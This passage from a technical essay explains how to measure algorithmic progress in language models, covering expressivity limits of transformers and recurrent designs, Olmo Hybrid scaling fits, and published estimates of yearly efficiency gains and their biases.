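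Experimenters should choose which abilities to test before they see the results, and include some that they expect to stay the same or get worse. Otherwise they can report only the tests that favour the new design. To break down the loss, they can split the test text into groups of tokens, such as recall tokens and the rest, and report each group's share of the text and its change in loss. Multiplying each share by its change and adding the results should give the change in average loss, which makes errors easy to spot. They should also report each gain with the range of compute tested, the number of seeds and the compute needed to produce an answer. If the old design never reached the target, they should report the gain as a lower bound.

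A forecaster who combines several improvements also has to keep the abilities separate. A twofold efficiency gain on MMLU from a new architecture and a tenfold gain on competition maths from reasoning training don't multiply into a twentyfold gain on any ability.

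## Testing for tasks an earlier design cannot do at any size

A multiplier for an ability exists only if the old design can reach that ability with enough compute. People who claim that it can't may mean any of three things:

| Claim about the old design | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpressible: no setting of the weights computes the function | A proof with its assumptions stated | One set of weights that works |
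| Unlearned: some weights compute it, but training doesn't find them | A description of such weights, plus failed runs with careful tuning | A better training recipe |
| Unaffordable: the design can learn the task, but at a cost nobody can pay | A measured curve of cost against difficulty, plus a budget | Cheaper hardware or a bigger budget |

If the earlier design cannot express the task at any size, no efficiency multiplier exists. If it can express the task but hasn't learned it, the multiplier is missing only for the training recipes that someone has tried. If it could learn the task but would need too much compute, the multiplier is finite but very large. A failed training run looks the same in all three cases, so an experimenter can't tell from the failure alone which one applies.

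The phrase "at any size" also needs qualifying, because most of the proofs concern one fixed model that has to handle inputs of every length. If the model can grow with the input, the task usually becomes possible, and the important question is how fast the model has to grow.

### Copying

The simplest proof concerns recurrent models, whose state has a fixed size. Suppose such a model reads n tokens, then a marker that tells it to repeat them. By that point, everything it retains about the text is in its state. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n different texts. If

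n·log₂(V) > b

there are more texts than states, so at least two texts leave the model in the same state. It then produces the same output for both and gets at least one of them wrong. Overall it can copy at most 2^b texts, which is a share 2^b / V^n of the total.

A state of one million 16-bit numbers holds 16 million bits. With a vocabulary of 50,257, each token takes 15.6 bits, so the model can reliably copy any text of up to about 1.02 million tokens at most. If the texts are only ten tokens longer than this limit, the model can copy fewer than one in 10⁴⁷ of them.

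*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for every model with a fixed-size state, regardless of how many parameters it has or how long it spends on each token. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, but it counts all possible texts equally, and most of those are random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable. At a loss of 2.5 nats per token, it carries about 3.6 bits per token, so a model that compressed it perfectly could fit about 4.4 million tokens into the same state.

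The bound doesn't prevent a transformer from copying long texts, because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies by looking up the last few tokens it wrote, finding where they occurred in the original and writing the token that came next. It can make a mistake only if the same run of tokens occurs twice. For 1,000 random letters and runs of five, the chance of such a repeat is below about 8%. The width this transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Its memory grows in proportion to the length, but the bound shows that no design could use much less.

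### Where trained recurrent models fail

In practice, recurrent models fail at copying long before their state is full. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. A string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit in 45 32-bit numbers. The transformers learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest the researchers managed to train, never learned to copy strings of 300 letters, though it could learn to copy shorter ones.

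They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Every design eventually copied 50 letters perfectly. Beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell almost immediately to zero, while the transformers got worse gradually. One transformer, with a position encoding designed for the look-up method, was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters. The recurrent models had learned something that worked only for the lengths they had seen, and the bound caused none of these failures.

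Changing the order of the input shows that memory is still what limits the recurrent models. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string and a short key from it, and asked for the letters that followed the key. The recurrent models did badly on strings longer than those in training when the key came after the string, because they had to store the whole string. They worked at every length tested when the key came first, since they only had to detect it as they processed the string.

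The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at equal size. But the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at finding one person's number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain on this task is more than about 7. Measured by perplexity, the transformer's gain is slightly below 1.

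According to Jelassi and colleagues, the largest Mamba model had enough room in its state for the texts in their copying tests. It still failed to copy any 300-token string once they had shuffled the word order, which makes text harder to compress. So Mamba's design can represent copying at these lengths, but the model had not learned to do it, or perhaps learning it would take an impractical amount of compute. The experiments can't rule out that a better training recipe or a larger model might succeed.

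### Tracking a changing state

Transformers have the opposite weakness, in state tracking. Suppose a text lists many swaps among five cups in a row, such as cups 1 and 3, then cups 3 and 5. Tracking the state means updating the arrangement after every swap. An LSTM can do this with the state it carries. A transformer has no such running state and processes all the tokens in parallel. The number of successive steps it can take depends on its number of layers, not on the length of the text.

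William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this intuition in 2023 by proving that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input's length, and a gate may test whether at least k of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can count, which is enough to work out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, but the final positions of the cups also depend on the order of the swaps.

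The class NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows the number of stages to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Composing permutations of five objects is one of its hardest problems. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in the class can be converted into this one, so researchers use it as the standard test. Five is the smallest number of objects for which all these conversions are possible. If one fixed transformer could compose permutations of five objects for text of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

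Many practical tasks contain this problem. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that tracking a chess game is as hard as composing permutations if the text gives each move only as a starting square and a target square. Evaluating a program that swaps variables can be as hard. Some other ways of writing these tasks reveal enough information to make them easier.

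The severity of the limit depends on how fast the depth has to grow with the length of the text. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂(n) rounds for n swaps, so 128 swaps need 7 rounds and 1,024 need 10. If each round takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the length of the text adds only one round's layers. In copying, by contrast, a recurrent model needs twice the state when the text is twice as long. A developer could therefore in principle push back the limit in the theorem about transformers by adding a few layers, if the model learns this method in training.

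### Which recurrent designs pass

A recurrent design isn't automatically able to track a state. Many recent designs use a linear update so that they can train on all positions in parallel:

h_i = A_i·h_(i−1) + B_i·x_i

Here h is the state, x is the current token, and A and B are matrices. In S4, an early design of this kind, A is the same at every step. In Mamba, A depends on the token but only scales each number in the state separately. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that either restriction keeps the design within TC⁰, so S4 and Mamba have the same kind of limit as transformers.

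A design can overcome this limit in two ways. One is to apply a nonlinear function at every step, as an LSTM does, but this prevents the model from training in parallel along the text. The other is to keep the update linear but multiply the state by a full matrix that depends on the current token and can mix the numbers in the state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal built a small design of this kind, IDS4, and proved that one layer of it can do the task.

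The Gated DeltaNet update described earlier can do the same. It multiplies the state by I − 2β·k·kᵀ. For a state with two entries and the key k = (1, −1)/√2, the result depends on β:

| β | Matrix | Effect on the two entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) | replaces both with their average |
| close to 1 | approximately rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | swaps them |

The original version of Gated DeltaNet stops at the equivalent of β = 1/2, so it can merge two entries but can't exchange them this way. The extended version has negative eigenvalues, which let its update reverse a direction in the state.

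Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested the theory with sequences from a group of 60 permutations of five objects. For each length, they looked for the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. One layer was enough for a simple recurrent network and IDS4 at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

But the models also needed more layers on a control task, which used a different group of 60 elements in which order also matters but which TC⁰ circuits can handle. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal suggest that the models may be unable to express even this easier task at a fixed depth, or may be able to express it but fail to learn it. Because of this control result, the rising depth on the harder task does not cleanly confirm the theorem.

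A network may also need far more memory to track a state when some moves are uncertain. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrent network can follow n objects with a state of n − 1 numbers when every move is certain. If some moves are uncertain, a network that keeps a probability for every possible arrangement needs n! numbers, which is 120 for five objects and about 3.6 million for ten.

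These results suggest that the change from the LSTM to the transformer involved a trade-off. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute, but the LSTM could already express a task that a fixed transformer probably can't. A single multiplier for the change leaves out that lost ability.

### How a chain of thought changes the result

The theorem about transformers assumes that the model answers immediately. If the model can first write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can record the arrangement of the cups after each swap. The written text then serves as a recurrent state, so producing each new arrangement is a small task of fixed size that requires only the previous arrangement and the next swap.

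The number of steps decides how much this helps:

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can express |
|---|---|
| None | problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | at most problems solvable with memory proportional to log n, a class fairly close to TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | all state tracking over a finite set of states, including permutations of five objects |
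| A power of n | every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The two middle rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) confirms the result for permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the match in the last row is exact, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of these results, reports that a transformer can imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited.

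Chain of thought can take a transformer beyond TC⁰ because each token it writes depends on the ones before it. Extra computation alone isn't enough. A transformer given many blank tokens after the question can do more computation, but it still processes them all in parallel and stays within TC⁰.

A chain of thought therefore lets a transformer do a task it otherwise couldn't express, but the model has to write out intermediate steps. A text with 1,000 swaps may need about 1,000 of them, produced one after another. A claim that transformers can't do a task is therefore incomplete without the number of steps they may write. These proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that training may not find them.

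### What the proofs assume

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A recurrent model can't copy texts that exceed its state | The state has a fixed number of bits |
| A transformer can't compose permutations of five objects | Fixed depth, no written steps, numbers with about log n bits, inputs of every length, and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| S4 and Mamba can't either | The same |
| A transformer with written steps can | Enough steps; no guarantee that training works |

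The precision assumption lets the number of bits per number grow with the logarithm of the text's length, n. For a million tokens, log₂(n) is about 20, so the model can use a fixed multiple of 20 bits per number. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32. The difference has little effect on the impossibility results, because a model with fewer bits can't express more. But it matters for a proof that a design can do something, because the weights in the proof may need more precision than the hardware provides.

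The impossibility results also concern the worst case. A model that fails on some unusual sequence of a million swaps may still handle nearly every sequence that occurs in real text.

### Olmo Hybrid on synthetic tasks

Attention is better suited to copying and recurrence to state tracking, so a hybrid model that combines them might do both. Merrill and colleagues tested this idea in their April 2026 work on Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model introduced earlier, whose Gated DeltaNet layers have negative eigenvalues.

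A hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can provably do more than a model with only one of the two. One example is a program that stores a long list of bits and five variables that point to positions in it, swaps the variables many times, and then reads the bit that one of them points to. A transformer can't follow the swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and a recurrent model can't store the list once the list is too large for its state. A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to follow the swaps and its attention layers to look up the bit. With enough blank tokens added to the input, hybrids can express every problem in NC¹ (in a version of the class in which one simple rule generates the circuits for all input lengths).

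To see whether training finds these solutions, Merrill and colleagues trained small models with four layers on short programs. The table gives accuracy with 128 updates, 128 stored bits, or both:

| Design | State tracking | Recall | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Gated DeltaNet in every layer | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
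| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The pattern matches the theory, but some failures have a different cause from the one the theory describes. The pure Gated DeltaNet model had four layers with four heads each. If each head keeps a table of at least 64 × 64 numbers, the state holds more than a million bits at 16-bit precision. The model still couldn't reliably recall one of 128 bits, even though it had trained on lists of that length. As with Jelassi and colleagues' models, the state had room for a solution that the model didn't learn in training.

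The transformer's result on state tracking has a similar problem. The four-layer model scored only 51% with four updates and 28% with eight, and a theorem about ever longer inputs can't explain a failure at such short lengths. Combining updates in pairs takes two rounds for four updates and three for eight, so four layers should be enough to express a solution, or at least to come much closer.

How Merrill and colleagues chose which run to report may have made the transformer's results on short inputs look worse. For each design, they picked the run with the highest accuracy on the longest inputs. The transformer could only guess at those lengths, so the choice among its runs was close to random, and another run may have done better on short inputs. The contrast between 23% and 100% is good evidence that the hybrid learns state tracking more easily, but weaker evidence that the transformer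 had reached a limit set by its design.

### Olmo Hybrid's scaling fits

If hybrids can do things that transformers can't, their advantage on ordinary text might appear as a lower limit on the loss, a faster drop in loss with scale, or a constant saving. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes, nominally from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on up to 160 tokens per parameter and measured its loss at five points. Before each measurement they lowered the learning rate to zero, so one long run could stand in for five finished ones. They used the same data and optimiser settings for all three designs.

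They then fitted the law for parameters and tokens from the first section, L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q, to each design.

| Fit with all five constants free | E | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hybrid | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The uncertainty ranges for the exponents overlap widely, so the fits give no evidence that one design has a steeper slope than another. They also don't show whether the designs have different floors, since the transformer's floor, E, could be anywhere from 1.11 to 1.87.

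For a sharper comparison, Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and refitted the other constants. The data coefficient Q was then 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the 95% ranges no longer overlapped. That difference alone means the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to shrink the data term to the same size. They consider this result the most robust.

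The lower Q depends on the fixed exponents. The same fit puts the hybrid's E about 0.03 nats above the transformer's, whereas the free fit put it below. With the published constants, the fixed-exponent fit predicts nearly equal losses for the two full-sized 7-billion-parameter models, but the hybrid finished with a loss of 2.14 and the transformer with 2.17. The lower Q describes the small models well, but it isn't enough on its own to predict the gain at larger scale.

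The free fit predicts the full-sized models better, with an error of about 0.3% for each 7-billion-parameter model and 1.7% for a 32-billion-parameter transformer. Its predicted losses for compute-optimal models imply that the transformer would need about 1.6 to 1.7 times the hybrid's compute to reach the same loss, at every level from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. If the fit is right, this compute-equivalent gain is nearly independent of scale.

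Merrill and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the saving in tokens at a fixed loss of 2.474, which grows from 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. Because the target loss is fixed, the larger models in the comparison train on very little text, and at 70 billion parameters the transformer would use only 9 billion tokens. The growth therefore doesn't mean that the gain rises with compute. The estimates are also very uncertain. For five of the six sizes they list, all but 3 billion parameters, the 95% range includes the possibility of no saving.

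### Why an ability might appear as efficiency

The fits show a modest constant gain, though the proofs might have led us to expect a limit that the earlier design could not pass at any size. Merrill and colleagues explain this by extending the quantization model, a theory of scaling laws by Michaud and colleagues. In that model, predicting text consists of a huge number of small, separate tasks, some common but most rare. A model learns each task once it has seen enough examples, starting with the most common. Each new task reduces the average loss by less than the one before, so the loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each task all at once.

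Merrill and colleagues add the assumption that a design can express only some of the tasks. A share ε is inexpressible, but the model can still approximate those tasks by memorising answers for common inputs. An expressible task takes T examples to learn and an inexpressible one takes T′, which is larger. If the model eventually does equally well on both kinds, the data coefficient rises by the factor

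1 − ε + ε·(T′/T)^q

The exponent q doesn't change, because it depends only on how quickly tasks become rarer. Suppose a hybrid can express every task, while a transformer can't express 4% of them and needs 1,000 times as many examples for those. With q = 0.22, the transformer's coefficient is 14% higher, about the difference that Merrill and colleagues measured. The 4% and the 1,000 are made up, and many other pairs of values would fit equally well.

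On this account, the same change can both multiply efficiency and add a capability. No fixed transformer can follow sequences of swaps of every length, but ordinary text contains mostly short and common cases, and a transformer can learn those from more examples. The multiplier measured on average loss is then finite. If memorising never works as well as a real solution, the transformer's loss has a higher floor, and no multiplier exists for losses below it. Merrill and colleagues found no clear sign of a higher floor, but their two fits differ on which design has the lower one, so the question is open.

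Finding results that fit the theory is easier than testing it. The theory assumes that a model has higher loss on tasks it cannot express, so greater expressivity must lower the loss. Nobody has measured ε or T′ for real text.

The most direct check of the theory counts against it. Removing negative eigenvalues ruined the small hybrid's state tracking, so if the theory is right, removing them should also make language models less efficient. It made almost no difference. At the nominal size of 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues scored 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte of text on a set of benchmarks, where lower is better. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, or that even the restricted version can express things that transformers can't.

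Hybrids made with Mamba2, a later version of Mamba also regarded as limited to TC⁰, give mixed evidence. They did worse than the Gated DeltaNet hybrids at every size, which fits the theory. But they beat the transformer at six of the seven sizes, with only about 5 to 8% more parameters and no known advantage in state tracking. The full-sized Olmo Hybrid was also behind on code at the end of pretraining, although the proofs would suggest the clearest benefit there. Better state tracking may contribute to the hybrid's efficiency, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

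### A protocol for separating a wall from a slope

An experimenter who suspects that an old design can't do a task could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a synthetic task with a known requirement, such as the bits of state needed for copying or the depth needed for composing permutations. Make the inputs random so that the model can't memorise them, and report the score from guessing.

2. Add a control that looks the same but lacks the suspected difficulty. Jelassi and colleagues moved the key to the front of the string, and Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used an easier group with the same number of elements. If the old design fails the control too, the suspected limit isn't the whole explanation.

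3. Train on every length in the main test, and test longer inputs separately. A model that copies 50 letters but not 60 may only have failed to generalise.

4. Increase the length and the model's size together in a grid. Vary depth and state size separately, because a wider model is no help if the task needs more layers.

5. Tune every design equally, with several learning rates and seeds. Choose the best run separately for each length and then confirm it with new seeds, so that a lucky run doesn't decide the result. Report how many seeds succeed.

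6. At each size, keep training until more examples stop helping. Record the longest input that the model handles with at least 90% accuracy.

The resulting grid can show several patterns:

| What happens to the longest input solved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It keeps growing with more training at the same size | A slope: the old design needs more compute, and the multiplier is finite |
| It stops near the calculated limit, and only more of the limiting resource moves it | A wall for each fixed model |
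| It stops far below the limit, and a new recipe or extra intermediate labels move it | The task was unlearned |
| It grows with model size, but the cost of the required length exceeds any budget | The task is unaffordable |

A plateau far below the limit is the hardest result to interpret, because there is always another training recipe to try. A useful check is to set the weights by hand to a known solution and then continue training. If the model keeps the solution, the design can represent it, and ordinary training had failed to find it. If the hand-set model fails, the solution may need more numerical precision than the hardware provides.

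When the longest input a model can handle grows with its size, the experimenter should report the multiplier separately for each input length. To copy a text, a recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the text's length, so the transformer's advantage can keep growing as texts get longer. A gain measured on strings of 300 letters is weak evidence for the gain on strings of 30,000, even if the training compute is the same.

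## Estimating a rate from the record of published models

Few people can afford to train old and new designs side by side at the size of a commercial model, so researchers also estimate algorithmic progress from published models, using each model's release date, training compute and test results. They report a yearly rate, such as a threefold fall in the compute needed for the same result.

Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from published models in two ways. The first is to pick a level of performance, find the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and fit a line to the logarithm of that compute. This method requires few assumptions, but the line is often fitted to only a handful of models. The second is to fit a scaling law to many models at once, with an added term that lets efficiency grow over time. This uses every model, but the estimate depends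 on whether the law is right.

### Tracking the least compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained most of the later designs from public code and counted the operations each one used before it matched AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year.

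Most of the gain came from faster learning. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

The result is sensitive to details of the training runs. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the later networks, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 but made little difference to final accuracy. The rate also varied between tasks. In translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in the three years between a 2014 recurrent model and the transformer.

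This method measures progress only after a capability first exists, so it leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so there was no earlier compute figure to compare with AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown think that new capabilities probably account for more of the progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. For example, they guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at Go could have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute. They add that such a ratio can become too large to mean much, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

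### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results from 2012 to 2023 on three long-established test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called the Penn Treebank. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which were all available for about 231 of the more than 400 models.

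They took the law for parameters and tokens from the first section and let both become more effective with time:

L = E + P/(N·e^(a·t))^p + Q/(D·e^(b·t))^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters (N) and data (D). A model released at time t counts as if it had e^(a·t) times its actual number of parameters. Because compute is about 6·N·D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The preprint's preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, so a + b is about 0.99 and the gain is about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

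*Algorithmic progress in language models* has been published with two different uncertainty ranges for this result. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The abstract of the later NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The NeurIPS range is much wider because it pools many versions of the law, whereas the preprint's covers only the preferred one. The main text of the NeurIPS version gives nearly the same range as its abstract, 1.7 to 22.5 months, but labels it a 95% interval. Both versions put the central estimate at about 8 months, but quoting only "5 to 14 months" leaves out most of the uncertainty over which law to fit.

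Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the law by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version, which keeps the exponents p and q fixed for all years, explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, explain 88% to 91%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether newer methods shift the scaling line sideways, as a constant multiplier would, or make it steeper.

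Extrapolating the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. They warn against concluding that all the modern methods together would let a tiny model match a huge one, since some of those methods may do little at small scale.

### Counting the transformer in years

To estimate what the transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues added a constant to the law that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. Their data had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones. The fitted reduction was 4.6%, which is equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 7.2× gain takes about two years, which is why the transformer is often said to equal almost two years of progress.

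The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.3× to 45.7×, so at the same halving time the transformer could be equivalent to between 14 months and nearly four years of algorithmic progress. The figure of about 60× that Ho and colleagues also mention comes from Hernandez and Brown's translation comparison, not from this fit.

A constant percentage also rules out most of the growth with scale that Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments. The estimated gain barely changes, from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵, but the form of the law made that almost inevitable. Ho and colleagues also did not control for context length, although Kaplan and colleagues had found the transformer's advantage mainly late in a passage.

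For the other models alone, the central estimate of the rate was 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. That interval is too wide to show whether recurrent models were improving at all.

### Newer estimates from benchmarks

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and most newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of s·(c − d) that rises from 0 to 100% and equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

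The next step relates capability to training compute C:

c = k·ln(C) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each:

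| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

The average k is 0.168 and Δb is 0.297, which gives exp(1.77), or about 6× a year, with a full range of 1× to 50×. If additional compute raises capability only a little, as in the LLaMA 3.1 family, better methods and data must account for more of the observed improvement, and the exponential magnifies the difference. The rate for the whole industry therefore depends heavily on a slope measured on twelve models from one company.

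Ho, Denain and colleagues say they assume the gain is the same at every scale. They didn't have enough data to test whether better methods raise k, which would make the gain larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Their estimate of 6× therefore isn't evidence that the gain is independent of scale.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the least compute used to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks, among models from 2023 to 2025. The median yearly gain across score levels is 16×, and an average with subjective weights is 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. The researcher's overall guess for the coming year is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to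 200×.

This rate measures catch-up, or how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A developer catching up can train on the answers of a model that already has the capability, which a developer at the frontier cannot do, so catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. The estimate also uses reasoning models' scores at their highest effort but counts only their training compute, so it includes gains from the extra computation they use to answer without counting that computation.

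One critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficiently trained models, especially Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic argued that the developers of such models had used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods, so the next model with the same score would look like a breakthrough. When the MIRI researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong, but the average is still fragile, since removing only two models lowered it this much.

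The average depends even more on a single score level. At a score of 45, the compute needed appears to fall about 30,000-fold a year, an estimate based on models released within seven months of one another. Grok 3 set the starting point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. That difference is too large to come from a week of discoveries. Without this level, the weighted average would fall from 57× to about 25×. The median of 16× is a better summary because one extreme level can't change it much.

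Short intervals can give even stranger rates. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

Errors in the compute estimates also bias the result, because the method always selects the lowest estimate. Suppose ten models used the same compute, but outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of three. The lowest estimate will usually be about five times too low. If only one model had reached the level a year earlier, using that same amount of compute, an analyst would see roughly a fivefold gain that had not occurred.

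In a 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, finds that published estimates, including their error bars, range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own guess, which counts all training compute, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none |
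| Ho and colleagues, preprint | predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | the same | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× to 57× | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× (80%) |
| Ho's 2026 guess | all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

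The increase down the table doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because the newer estimates use benchmarks instead of loss and include some of the gains from reasoning training, which the 2024 paper excluded. Benchmark scores can also overstate progress if developers train their models for the tests. Ho thinks this justifies only a small correction, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

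Ho gives two main reasons for believing that the gain is at least several-fold a year. First, different approaches give rates of that size. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on similar records of published models and can share the same biases. Second, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

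### When better laboratories use more compute

The time term in these laws gives every model from the same year the same efficiency. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and a laboratory's methods may influence how much compute it uses. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can make the estimated rate far too low or far too high.

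Take two laboratories that both become three times as efficient each year. The large one uses ten times the compute of the small one and has methods twice as good:

| Year | Laboratory | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | 10²² | 1 | 10²² |
| 1 | Large | 10²³ | 2 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 2 | Small | 10²³ | 3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | Large | 10²⁴ | 6 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

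An analyst sees each model's compute and results, but not its efficiency. Within each year, the model with ten times the compute has 20 times the effective compute, and the analyst attributes the whole difference to compute. To estimate progress over time, the analyst compares the two models trained with 10²³ FLOP. The later one has only 1.5 times the effective compute of the earlier one, because it comes from the weaker laboratory. If a tenfold increase in compute appears to produce a 20-fold gain, a 1.5-fold gain appears to require only 10^(log 1.5/log 20), or about 1.4, times the compute. The fitted rate is therefore 1.4× a year, although the true rate is 3×.

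If the small laboratory had the better methods instead, the estimated rate would be too high rather than too low. Ten times the compute would seem to raise effective compute by only a factor of 5, while the later model with 10²³ FLOP would have 6 times the effective compute of the earlier one. The same calculation then gives a rate of 13× a year. The law fits all four models perfectly in both cases, so a close fit does not show that the estimated rate is correct.

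Tracking the least compute doesn't avoid the problem. In the table, the large laboratory reaches an effective compute of 2 × 10²³ in the first year with 10²³ FLOP. By the second year it could reach the same level with a third of that, but it doesn't train such a small model. The least compute on record is still 10²³ FLOP, so progress appears to be zero.

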